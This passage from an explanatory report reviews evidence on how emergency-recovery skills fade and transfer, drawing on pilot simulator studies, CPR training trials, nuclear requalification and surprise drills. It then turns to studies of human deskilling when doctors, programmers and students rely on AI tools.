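An older experiment helps to fill this gap because it measured people before and after a break from practice. Casner and colleagues recount that in 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots in instrument flying until they were proficient, then tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls if they had learned to do so well, but their memory for procedures and other mental skills had deteriorated significantly. The two studies have different weaknesses, so their agreement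 makes it more credible that mental skills fade faster than handling skills.

Gardlin and Sitterley noted that people generally retain continuous tasks, such as keeping a pointer on a moving target, better than sequences of separate steps, but they rejected the idea that these are two basic kinds of skill. Steering has a built-in pattern because each movement follows from the last, while early experimenters often used random sequences of switches that no real operator would face. Later experiments suggested that how well a task is organized affects retention more than whether it is continuous. If so, people may remember an emergency procedure longer when they understand why each step follows the one before.

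Hand control does fade with too little use. Casner and colleagues describe the pilots whom Ebbatson and colleagues tested in 2010 as rusty, but making few errors large enough to matter in operation. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, reports more serious lapses in an experiment at the Technical University of Munich. It compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers from one European airline. The airline assigned nearly all of them to the study as part of their normal duties, so the study did not rely on keen volunteers. The captains averaged about 15,000 flying hours and the first officers about 3,400, but in the past 30 days the captains had made only 3.4 landings each, compared with 16.6 for the first officers.

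Each pilot approached Munich near the end of a simulated night flight, had to abandon the first landing, and then lost the autopilot and flight director. Seven of the 27 captains strayed outside the limits that pilots must meet to keep their licences, compared with two of the 30 first officers. That difference could be due to chance, but the captains' typical deviations were also more than twice as large as the first officers', and chance is very unlikely to explain that. These limits were stricter than those in Casner's study, which may be why more pilots failed.

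The captains were also 20 years older on average, flew a much heavier aircraft and had spent their latest simulator sessions mostly on command decisions, so lack of practice is only one possible cause. A larger follow-up, Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the Needles* (2016), addressed part of this problem by testing captains and first officers from both long-haul and short-haul fleets. Fleet was the strongest predictor of accuracy, and recent practice mattered significantly more than total experience or time since flight school. Ebbatson had also found in 2009 that flying in the few weeks before a test influenced performance more than total career hours.

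An airline therefore can't assume that its most senior pilots are the best at flying by hand. Two or three landings a month would easily satisfy the US rule on recent experience, but the research suggests that may be too few for some pilots.

### How often should people repeat resuscitation training?

None of the pilot studies randomly assigned people to practise more or less often, but studies of cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) have. CPR is a good skill to study because many health workers rarely need it but must get it right immediately when they do, and a manikin can measure every chest compression.

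In *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills* (2019), Anderson and colleagues assigned 167 people to train every one, three, six or 12 months. In each session, participants practised for two minutes at a time, with coaching and a display of their performance, until they reached an excellent standard or had made three attempts. An attempt was excellent if at least 90% of compressions were 50 to 60 millimetres deep, at a rate of 100 to 120 a minute, with the chest fully released after each one.

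After a year, 58% of those who trained monthly met this standard, compared with 26% of those who trained every three months, 21% every six months and 15% once a year. Even with monthly training, about four in ten fell short. The monthly group also had many more sessions, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the interval from that of the total amount of practice.

In *Training interval in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, Oermann, Krusmark and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 475 nursing students to take four CPR sessions spaced a day, a week, a month or three months apart, and 396 finished. Each session began with a test before any new training, and the pass mark was 75%.

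| Time between sessions | Compressions: first test | Compressions: fourth test | Ventilation: first test | Ventilation: fourth test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 61.7% | 90.0% | 18.4% | 88.1% |
| One week | 54.9% | 87.8% | 15.9% | 85.1% |
| One month | 54.8% | 83.2% | 18.1% | 78.2% |
| Three months | 59.6% | 80.6% | 22.8% | 68.1% |

All the students held a certificate in basic life support, but their average scores on the first test were well below the pass mark, especially for ventilation (delivering air). Their certificates were therefore little evidence of their current skill.

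The daily group took the fourth test one day after their third session, while the quarterly group had gone three months without practice. The daily group's high scores show that closely spaced sessions teach a beginner quickly, but they aren't an argument for daily refreshers, because the trial doesn't show how those students would have done three months later. The quarterly group's average compression scores rose at every test, even though each test followed a three-month break, so the students were retaining part of what they learned and building on it. Their average ventilation score also improved, but it was still below the pass mark at the fourth test.

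Very short sessions can prevent some of the loss. The review *Basic Life Support Training Methods for Health Science Students* describes a trial with 606 nursing students in which one group practised for six minutes a month and the other did not practise. Over a year, the students without practice began to press less deeply and deliver less air, but the two groups did not differ in hand position or compression rate. The researchers tested a different random subgroup every three months, so earlier tests did not serve as practice. Most employers could spare the 72 minutes a year that this practice takes.

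In *Analysis of acquisition and retention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation skills*, Silva, Couto and colleagues (2025) compared medical students who trained every three months with those who trained every six. Both groups reached a median score of 98%, and they conclude that six months may be sufficient. I would not rely on this, because the trial had only 43 students, who received feedback from the manikin during the assessment, and many had performed CPR on real patients in the previous six months. Anderson and colleagues also found no clear difference between three and six months, but in their trial about three-quarters of each group missed the standard.

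How often people need to practice a skill therefore depends partly on how well they need to perform it. Quarterly practice brought the average nursing student up to a 75% pass mark for chest compressions, but many of Anderson's participants fell short of excellence even with monthly practice.

### Requalification in nuclear control rooms

Nuclear power is closer to Bainbridge's original problem than CPR is, because control-room operators supervise automatic equipment and seldom face the emergencies they train for. A US regulation, 10 CFR 55.59, requires licensed operators to go through continuous requalification in cycles of no more than two years. They must pass a written examination in each cycle and an operating test every year. They must also carry out a list of tasks on the plant or a simulator, and repeat some of them every year, including the response to a loss of coolant or electrical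 power.

This schedule is stricter than the one for airline pilots, who repeat the unreliable-airspeed exercise every two years. It also covers more of the recovery process, because an operator facing a simulated loss of coolant has to recognize it from the instruments and choose a procedure before touching the controls. The annual test may itself help preserve the skill, if Tatel's finding about occasional performance applies to control rooms.

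Regulators cannot learn from examination results how quickly operators would lose their skill without this programme, or whether half as much training would be enough. Finding out would require withholding training from a group of licensed operators, which no regulator would allow. The nuclear schedule is best understood as a cautious judgement about how much harm a serious accident would do, and an organization with less at stake has no strong reason to copy it.

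### Which parts of recovery need the most practice?

The evidence for frequent practice is strongest for diagnosis and for keeping track of a changing situation. Pilots in Casner's study almost always noticed a fault and could usually control the aircraft, but many either did not check what the fault was or lost their place in the procedure. Pilots in Mengelkoch's study had similar trouble after four months without flying. An organization that can run only a few drills should therefore spend more of them on working out what is wrong than on repeating a familiar response, as long as its people first learned the basic actions well.

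Casner and colleagues warned that their reassuring results for hand control might not apply to future pilots who receive less basic training. A newcomer who has always worked alongside automation may need a period of intensive practice, like the nursing students' daily sessions, before occasional refreshers are enough.

It is harder to say how much practice people need to notice that something is wrong. The pilots in the simulator knew that researchers were watching and probably expected a problem. On an ordinary night flight, when their minds wander a fifth of the time, they might have been slower to notice. Researchers have paid even less attention to how people decide what to do, since most of these experiments told people which task to perform and scored how well they did it.

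No single practice interval could suit all of these skills. Even within CPR, students who went a year without practice still placed their hands correctly, but their compressions became too shallow. The right interval also depends on how well people learned the skill, how often they use it in ordinary work and how much harm a poor first attempt would do. Software engineers also need to practice again whenever the system changes enough to make a remembered procedure obsolete.

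An organization can find a suitable interval between drills by testing its own people after different lengths of time without practice. It should score their first attempt, before they have warmed up, and time each part of the recovery separately. If most of them act correctly but diagnose slowly, repeating the whole drill more often would waste time on the part they already do well.

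## Does drilled skill hold up when the failure is a surprise?

People can retain a skill and still fail to use it in a real failure, because real failures seldom look like the drill. Casner and colleagues tested pilots in 2014 and found that they could still fly well by hand, but many mishandled unexpected instrument failures. Transfer is the psychological term for using a practised skill in a situation that differs from the practice. Poor transfer can look like skill decay, since both leave someone struggling with a task they once did well, but repeating the same drill more often fixes only decay.

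An announced drill is easier than a surprise failure because people don't have to notice the problem or work out what it is. A pilot who knows that an engine will fail on takeoff only has to respond. Even when pilots aren't told what will happen in a simulator, they learn what to expect. According to Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World, Part 2*, they quickly interpret the slightest oddity during a simulated takeoff as an engine failure, though real takeoffs go wrong in many other ways.

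The old stall exercise was just as predictable. Carbaugh, a speaker quoted in the FAA's *Rebuilding Stall Defenses* (2022), said it was often a scripted manoeuvre that pilots flew with precision to prepare for a check ride. Pilots don't set up a real stall, but an airline training supervisor quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation said they had more trouble setting up the exercise to their evaluators' satisfaction than recovering from it.

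### The same emergency, expected and unexpected

In an experiment published in 2013, Casner, Geven and Williams put 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator and gave them emergencies in the form they knew from training. According to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release about the study, all 18 pilots responded correctly to every one. When the researchers presented the same emergencies in unfamiliar ways, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors. Geven attributed this to ordinary drills giving people no practice in recognizing an emergency in the many forms it can take.

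Landman, Groen and colleagues note in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017) that the pilots in Casner's study also took longer to respond when an emergency was unexpected. They add that Casner's team did not report checking whether the pilots were really surprised. Landman's team did check this in their own experiment.

Twenty airline pilots, with an average of almost 7,000 flying hours, attended a briefing on stalls and practised recovering from eight upsets in a simulator. Four of these were stalls, and the pilots repeated the last one until they could recover properly. Each pilot then faced the same stall twice, once with warning and once as a surprise. In both, a tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds. For the expected stall, the researchers told the pilot that it would happen on crossing a landmark. For the surprise stall, they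 led the pilot to believe that the experiment had moved on to illusions of movement. They then asked the pilot to rate motion sickness using a scale low in the cockpit, so that the pilot was looking away from the instruments when the stall began. The order of the two stalls varied between pilots.

The researchers scored each recovery on four steps from the FAA's recommended procedure.

| Step | Pilots who met the standard when expecting the stall (of 20) | Pilots who met it when surprised (of 20) |
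|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the automatic throttle first | 11 | 6 |
| Start by pushing the nose down | 16 | 6 |
| Respond promptly to the stall warning and avoid setting it off again | 10 | 5 |
| Use the trim to help hold the nose down | 9 | 3 |

Fourteen of the 20 pilots met fewer of these standards when surprised, and none met more. Their average time to first response doubled from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds, though some of that delay probably came from looking away. All of them still recovered safely, and the extra height they lost when surprised averaged less than 200 feet.

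These pilots had practised stalls only minutes earlier, so they can't have lost the skill through lack of use. Fear doesn't seem to explain the result either, because they did not report significantly more anxiety in the surprise stall. Landman and colleagues attribute the difference to the mental effort of replacing one understanding of a situation with another, which pilots have to do before the right procedure comes to mind. One pilot described having a different "mental image" of the task and needing to switch. But many pilots missed steps even when they expected the stall, so they had not fully mastered the procedure. More thorough training might make the skill more resistant to surprise.

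### Thirty minutes of varied practice

In 2018, the same Dutch group published an experiment on whether a different kind of practice would help. Twenty airline pilots, in two groups of ten, flew a simulator that had a jet's cockpit but handled like a light twin-engine propeller aircraft, which was largely unfamiliar to them. If one engine of such an aircraft fails, the other turns and rolls the aircraft to one side. Pilots counter this with the rudder and ailerons, the movable panels that turn and bank the aircraft. These lose force as the aircraft slows, and below about 80 knots they can no longer overcome the uneven thrust. Adding power at that point makes the roll worse.

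Both groups flew 14 short runs, about 30 minutes in all. Six runs had an engine failure on takeoff, four an engine failure on the way to a runway, and four a rudder failure. Pilots in the control group knew in advance what would fail and repeated one kind of failure several times before moving to the next. The other group faced the failures in mixed order, and the researchers varied the timing, the wind and the side of the fault. Before the first run of each pair, these pilots knew only that something would go wrong. Afterwards, the researchers explained what had failed and how to respond.

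In the main test, the pilots took off from a different airport. One engine gradually lost more than half its power, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised with each kind of fault separately, but they had not practised landing with them. They could succeed by landing fast enough to keep the controls effective, or by descending steeply with little power.

Nine of the ten pilots in the varied group landed on the runway, compared with two of ten in the control group. Of the other eight control pilots, four landed elsewhere and four lost control in the air. Three pilots in the control group had added power as the aircraft rolled. Chance alone would produce a gap this large, in either direction, only about once in 180 experiments, according to Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups. The size of the benefit is much less certain because each group had only ten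 pilots. The true success rate could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100% after varied practice, and from about 3% to 56% after predictable practice.

The varied group did not show better basic handling skills in a separate landing test, and did not name the faults significantly sooner in the main test. But they used power more sensibly. As they slowed through 80 knots, their working engine was at 19% of full throttle on average, compared with 56% in the control group. They also found the events easier to understand. Varied practice therefore seems to have taught them how speed, power and control affect one another, which they could apply to a problem they hadn't seen.

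During practice, the varied group had taken longer to identify the failures, so an instructor judging by those runs might well have concluded that the predictable drills worked better. An organization that judges its drills by how smoothly people complete them could make the same mistake.

The benefit did not extend to a different kind of surprise. Before the main test, all the pilots flew a takeoff in which the airspeed reading fell further and further below the true speed. The varied group took an average of 118 seconds to identify this fault and the control group 136 seconds, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A group of ten is too small to rule out a modest benefit, but the experiment gives no reason to think that varied engine drills make people good at handling surprises in general.

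The researchers tested the pilots in the same session as the training, so nobody knows whether the advantage would have lasted a month. They did not train either group to full proficiency, and they moved three pilots between groups to balance experience. Three pilots in the varied group lost control of roll during practice, which may have taught them a memorable lesson, though the difference between the groups remained significant when they were excluded. The experiment also can't show which change mattered most, because the varied group got mixed failures, changing conditions and less warning at once.

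Teaching people what to do when startled might help with a wider range of failures. For *Startle Effect Management*, an EASA study, the Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) and the airline KLM trained 40 volunteer pilots in a simple technique to use after an unexpected event. Pilots who applied it were better at collecting information. Classroom teaching worked better when combined with coaching in a simulator, but the researchers thought pilots would need more repetition for the training to remain effective. Pausing to collect information is useful only if it leads to the right diagnosis. The Flight Safety Foundation describes another startle-training study, in which 20 airline crews flew a high-altitude emergency similar to Air France 447's. Their success depended most on whether they identified the problem.

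### When a drill teaches the wrong response

People can also carry the wrong lessons from practice into a real emergency. Trainers use the term "negative training" for exercises that unintentionally teach false information or a harmful response. The first officer whose rudder movements tore the tail fin off American Airlines flight 587 had learned about the rudder on a course meant to prepare pilots for rare emergencies.

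The first officer had attended the airline's Advanced Aircraft Maneuvering Program in March 1997. According to Plane & Pilot's *Pedal To The Metal*, instructors taught that pilots could use the rudder to help control roll in an upset, and the training suggested that even full rudder might be appropriate in extreme situations. In one simulator exercise, pilots were told they were taking off behind a heavy Boeing 747, whose wake can roll a following aircraft. AIN's *NTSB report AA 587 spreads blame* (2007) reports that, after the crash, investigators said pilots should limit rudder use to crosswind landings and engine failures.

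In *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) attributed the accident to the first officer's "unnecessary and excessive rudder pedal inputs". It named the design of the aircraft's rudder system and elements of the airline's training programme as contributing factors. According to the findings, reproduced by FAA (2022), the simulator exercise could have led the first officer to overestimate wake turbulence and to develop ways of using the controls that would have a very different effect in a real aircraft.

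Training was not the only influence on the first officer. The NTSB found that he already tended to overreact to wake turbulence, and that this Airbus model had the lightest rudder pedals of any airliner it evaluated. Board members disagreed about the order in which to list the contributing factors. The staff's draft put training before the rudder design, and two members voted against reversing the order, according to the NTSB. The investigation cannot establish that the first officer would have flown differently without the course, but there is a strong case that a well-intended drill increased the danger.

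A more immersive drill may not always be better. The NTSB suggested that simulators without motion, or even simple computer displays, might teach pilots to recognize an upset with less risk of giving them false information. Pilots learn from what they feel, so a simulator that moves convincingly but responds wrongly to the controls may do more harm than a diagram.

Some instructors had a similar worry that modern stall training would teach pilots to ignore alarms. Pilots must respond to the first sign of a stall, but to practise recovering from a full stall they may have to fly past the warnings on purpose. Landman, Mol and colleagues tested this with 40 airline pilots in *Does deliberately going beyond alarms in stall recovery exercises lead to negative training?* Half the pilots slowed the aircraft themselves, through each warning in turn, before recovering. The others began from a paused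 simulation of a developing stall and had to act as soon as it started.

When the researchers later surprised the pilots with a stall, those who had practised flying past the alarms reacted in 2.4 seconds on average and the others in 2.5, so the feared delay did not appear. The first group also made slightly fewer mistakes when asked to tell stalls from other events, though this difference could be due to chance. Four pilots in the second group and none in the first mistook the shaking caused by flying too fast for a stall.

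Flying past the alarms may have had a drawback, though. Pilots who trained this way felt more rushed in the surprise stall than they had in an announced one before training, while the other group's ratings barely changed. They also pushed the nose down less forcefully than before training, which could mean better control or hesitation. Landman and colleagues recommend using both methods, so that pilots learn how a stall develops and practise responding immediately. Their advice is sensible, but they made many comparisons without correcting for how many they made, and they call the study exploratory.

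### Designing drills for failures nobody has practised

The evidence favours drills in which people know that something will go wrong but have to find out what. A software team might rehearse slow payments several times, each with a different cause, such as a full disk, a failed connection or a surge of customers. If the cause is always the database, engineers can succeed by remembering the answer. Organizers should reveal the cause afterwards and discuss the response, as the researchers did with the varied group in 2018. Otherwise, people might repeat a mistake or succeed without knowing why.

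The right amount of variation for a beginner is unknown. The pilots in the 2018 experiment already had thousands of flying hours. Someone who cannot yet restore a database in calm conditions may learn little from having to find out which database has failed. An organization could teach the basic steps in a predictable drill and then start varying it.

Drills should include false alarms too, although the evidence for this is less direct. In the recognition test with 40 pilots, 22% failed to recognize that an aircraft in a steep bank was not stalling, and 13% were misled by a false stall warning in level flight. The experiment used false alarms only to test pilots, so it can't show that training with them would help. But operators do have to judge which warnings to believe, as the crew of Qantas flight 72 did. Genuine warnings can also conflict. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a simulated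 stall near the ground in which an automatic voice told the crew to pull up, when they first had to lower the nose to regain lift.

Organizers also need to check that a response that succeeds in the drill would work on the live system. Engineers who practise on a lightly used copy of a service may learn to restart everything at once, which could overload the real one. Someone who knows how the live system behaves should review the exercise for shortcuts like this, especially when a simulator or test copy leaves something out.

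To find out whether skill transfers, an organization has to test people on a failure they have not practised. It could keep one failure out of its drills, use it once as a test, and compare the results with those from a familiar failure of similar difficulty. If people do much worse on the new one, they have probably learned particular answers instead of how the system works. Choosing the test failure takes imagination. Facebook, for example, had practised losing whole regions for years before it lost the network connecting them.

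No list of drills can include every failure. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022), in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, argue that "if this happens, do that" checklists will become less adequate as automation increases the number of states an aircraft can be in. The 2018 experiment suggests choosing drills that share a principle, such as how uneven thrust affects control, so that people can apply it in a combination nobody foresaw. Judging by the experiment's result with the false airspeed reading, they will probably need separate practice for problems that depend on a different principle.

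### Should live drills come without warning?

An unannounced failure on a working system would test whether people notice trouble during an ordinary shift. Even a varied drill does not test this if people know that it has begun. An unannounced failure would also expose them and their customers to the effects of surprise. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* (Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes surprise, which comes from a mismatch between events and expectations, from startle, an involuntary reaction to something sudden and intense. Startle can disrupt complex movements for up to ten seconds and impair how well people process information for 30 to 60 seconds. A mistake made in that minute could hurt somebody in an aircraft or a hospital, but not in a simulator.

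Simulator studies may also underestimate the stress. Landman's pilots reported little extra anxiety in the surprise stall, but they knew they could not crash. An engineer who mistakes a secret drill for a real outage that is costing the company money might be much more distressed. An employer who repeatedly deceives staff could also lose their trust, and after frequent secret drills, people might assume that the next alarm is another exercise. These harms are plausible, but the simulator experiments did not measure them.

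Organizations can get much of the benefit of variety without taking these risks. The pilots who did so well in the 2018 experiment knew before each pair of runs that a malfunction was coming, but not which one. An organization can therefore announce the day of a drill and keep the fault secret, much as Robbins did with Amazon's data centers. It can run the most dangerous scenarios in a simulator or on a copy of the system, where surprise doesn't harm customers.

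Unannounced live drills are best used only to check whether people notice a fault, and organizers should be able to reverse the fault immediately. Staff should know that such drills happen, even if they don't know when. Someone outside the exercise should watch throughout and have the authority to stop it if a real problem appears or the response starts to cause harm. For example, a hospital could stop a harmless test message from arriving and time how long staff take to notice, without cutting off the records they need to treat patients.

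## What happens to people's skill when AI does the daily work?

Pilots have used autopilots for decades, so researchers have had time to find out which flying skills fade. Doctors, programmers and students began handing work to AI much more recently. There is less evidence about them, and most of it covers hours or months rather than whole careers.

Three separate problems can arise when AI does the daily work. Experts who leave a task to AI may lose some of their skill. Beginners who rely on it from the start may never develop the skill, a problem called never-skilling. Medical educators now use that term too, according to *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026). Finally, anyone may do a task badly because the AI gave them a wrong answer, which can happen on their first day with the tool and doesn't mean they have lost any skill.

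### Doctors who got used to AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a flexible camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how well doctors worked without this software once they were used to it. Four Polish clinics introduced it in late 2021 and switched it on or off according to the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with 648 unaided ones from the three months after.

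The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without the software afterwards. The true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for the patients' age and sex did not remove it.

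This is the best-known evidence that using AI weakens experts' skill, but the decline doesn't look much like ordinary skill decay. The doctors still did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI in the second period, so they were hardly out of practice. A change in attention seems a more likely cause. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who come to rely on AI may be less motivated and less focused when they work without it, and cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies with AI.

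The patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics saw more people from their waiting lists instead. Total colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers did not know the reason for referral for more than a third of the patients in the main comparison.

The results with the software switched on add to this doubt. Doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, less than before it arrived, though the difference could be due to chance. In randomized trials, AI had raised detection by about eight percentage points on average. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that those trials may have exaggerated the benefit, because the doctors in the comparison groups had also become used to AI. A simpler explanation is that patients in the second period had fewer adenomas to find, which would lower the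 detection rates both with and without AI.

The drop was also uneven. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five women doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% for the 14 men, whose change could be due to chance. Rates fell most at the clinics where they had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. In a published reply to letters, they described the study as a way to generate hypotheses, not as a definitive finding.

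A larger study did not find the same loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres, which are quicker to record than adenomas because they don't need laboratory confirmation.

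| Doctors | Patients with a polyp found, before AI | With AI | After AI was withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's unaided performance changed significantly between the first period and the last. The result for the experienced doctors is still compatible with a fall to about 23%, so a moderate loss remains possible. AI had not helped these doctors find more polyps either. They may have paid little attention to it, in which case it was unlikely to weaken their skill.

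The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI. But after adjustment for differences between patients, they did no better without it at the end than at the beginning, even though they had about 17 more months of experience on average. If doctors at that stage normally improve, this could mean that they learned less than they otherwise would have. That is speculative, because several of them performed very few colonoscopies in the last period.

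The two studies do not necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors knew that the software would soon be back, while the Norwegian doctors had lost it permanently. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once people stop using AI. Even a temporary loss would matter in an outage, because people would still be used to having help when it began. The Polish study is closer to those conditions.

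There is little other evidence on doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, the Polish one. By contrast, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that training with AI improved the quality of doctors' later colonoscopies. That study covered only six doctors and used existing records, so the AI may not have caused the difference.

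### Programmers learning something new

The clearest experiment on never-skilling at work comes from Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools and so had no commercial interest in finding a problem. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half could use an AI chat assistant that could write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

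The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group without AI averaged 67%. The average AI user scored below about 77% of the people who had worked without it. The gap was widest on debugging questions, which test whether people can find out why code fails. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to the practice that programmers without AI got from running into more errors and having to fix them. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, but this difference could be due to chance.

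More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, so they were new to Trio but not to programming. Because they took the quiz right after the tasks, it can't show whether the gap would last, or whether the AI users would have caught up after a week with the library. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) acknowledges this and suggests that the effect may be larger with agents that carry out whole tasks. That is plausible, since such agents require even less thought from the user, but the trial did not test them.

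Scores varied with how people used the assistant. Seven people asked it only about concepts and fixed their own errors, and they averaged 65%, about the same as people without AI. Four had it write all their code and averaged 39%. Another four kept asking it to find or check their mistakes, and they were the slowest group and averaged 24%. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may already have been more interested in learning.

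In the researchers' first pilot study, before the main trial, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, a problem that may be familiar to managers. Clearer instructions reduced that only to about 25%, and the researchers eventually switched recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings.

### Students with a chatbot

In autumn 2023, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran a much larger experiment at a Turkish high school, with nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes. They assigned whole classes to practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, a guided AI tutor, or only their books and notes. Both AI tools used OpenAI's GPT-4. The paper, first titled *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*.

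In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised and then took an exam without help. Each exam problem closely resembled one they had just practised. The table shows their scores out of 100, adjusted for earlier grades and other differences between classes.

| What students practised with | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
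| Ordinary chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Guided tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower on the exam than those who had used books. Average scores were low, so this was a loss of 5.4 points out of 100, though the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from one point to ten. The programming trial also found a loss of 17, but that was in points out of 100, or about 25% of the other group's score.

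Bastani and colleagues think the students did poorly on the exam mainly because they had used the chatbot as a crutch, since their most common message was a request for the answer. The chatbot solved the practice problems correctly only about half the time, but the researchers found little sign that its mistakes explained the poor results. The students did not realize that they had learned less, so people who would struggle without AI may not ask for more practice.

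The guided tutor had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, and was instructed to give hints without revealing the answer. Its users did far better than the book group during practice and about as well in the exam. The guidance seems to have prevented the harm but did not produce extra learning. The experiment can't separate the benefit of accurate help from the benefit of withholding answers, because the tutor did both.

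Since the students took each exam immediately after practising, the study measures what they failed to learn in one lesson, not how they performed months later. A newer study, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), found a similar effect with logic puzzles, which people solved first without AI, then with simulated AI help on request, then without it again. People asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once it was gone.

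*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 members of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Members whose practice records showed more signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly. This pattern did not appear among members on the rosters of two elite contests. The contests may select people who use AI to support their practice rather than replace it. The study inferred AI use from the records, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment.

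Not every experiment has found harm. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners with an AI code generator wrote better programs in less time. When they later had to work without it, they did as well as beginners who had not used it, and they still showed no sign of harm a week later. They also had to modify code by hand during training, which may have made them read and understand the AI's code, though the study did not test this explanation.

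Experiments like these are too small and too short to show what is happening across a profession. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that companies can see how much their staff produce with AI, but not what they are learning, and it does not claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale. Shen and Tamkin cite one survey that links frequent AI use to weaker critical thinking, and another in which office workers reported putting in less mental effort when they used AI. But people who dislike mental effort may be the most eager to use AI, so surveys can't show which came first.

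### When the AI is wrong

In the talk about AI and software incidents, Reed cited a study of nurses who worked with AI predictions. They performed 53% to 67% better than they did without the AI when its predictions were most accurate, but 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading.

The figures evidently come from *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025). Participants judged from remote monitoring data which patients were heading for an emergency, with different combinations of AI recommendations and explanations. The American Organization for Nursing Leadership's summary, *Study offers insights on using AI in health care*, gives the improvement as 50% to 60%. Reed calls the participants nurses, but the summary reports that 450 of the 462 were nursing students and only 12 were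 licensed nurses. Experienced nurses might be better at spotting a bad prediction, but 12 are too few to tell.

The study must have measured the 120% fall on some scale other than the number of correct answers, which can't drop by more than 100%. A hospital therefore can't use the figure to estimate how many more emergencies its staff would miss.

The study measured people's performance while they used AI, not whether they had lost any skill. A participant who followed a bad prediction might have judged the same patient correctly alone. The finding is still relevant to recovery, because an engineer who accepts an AI agent's wrong diagnosis may spend an hour repairing the wrong thing. According to Reed, performance held up better when people saw only the AI's explanation, without its recommendation. That suggests having AI gather and present evidence and leaving the conclusion to a person,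 at least when the AI's accuracy is uncertain.

In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*, Morey argues that no algorithm will ever be perfect, so people and AI together have to be able to cope when the algorithm performs badly. To do that, people need enough skill of their own to notice that something is wrong. Shen and Tamkin's result is worrying because the skill that suffered most in their trial was finding errors in code.

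### Software engineers who join late

Companies increasingly use AI to respond to outages. It can summarize the discussion, suggest a cause, propose a repair and write the code for it. InfoQ's *AI Is Transforming Incident Response* reports a discussion among people from Uptime Labs, Rootly and Reed's employer, Chime, about what this leaves for engineers to do.

They apply Bainbridge's argument about automation to AI. AI will handle the routine failures, so engineers will get less practice and be left with the unusual ones. Engineers will also join an investigation later, after an AI agent has done much of it, and will still be responsible for the outcome, possibly without the expertise to judge the AI's recommendations. Reed adds that junior engineers may consult the AI instead of building their own understanding of the system, which would be never-skilling.

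The argument is persuasive, but the evidence specific to incident response is almost entirely anecdotal. Reed told the audience that the stories were crowdsourced from other incident specialists. In one, a team asked AI to translate part of a program from the programming language Java into another, Go. The new code caused a second incident. It had no automated tests, and nobody on the team knew Go well enough to review it easily. Reed estimated that this made the incident two or three times as long, but acknowledged having no way to prove it.

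The story shows how badly AI can serve people who can't check its work. The engineer who wrote the service had left long before, and the team turned to AI because its members lacked the knowledge, so the story is not evidence that AI erodes skill.

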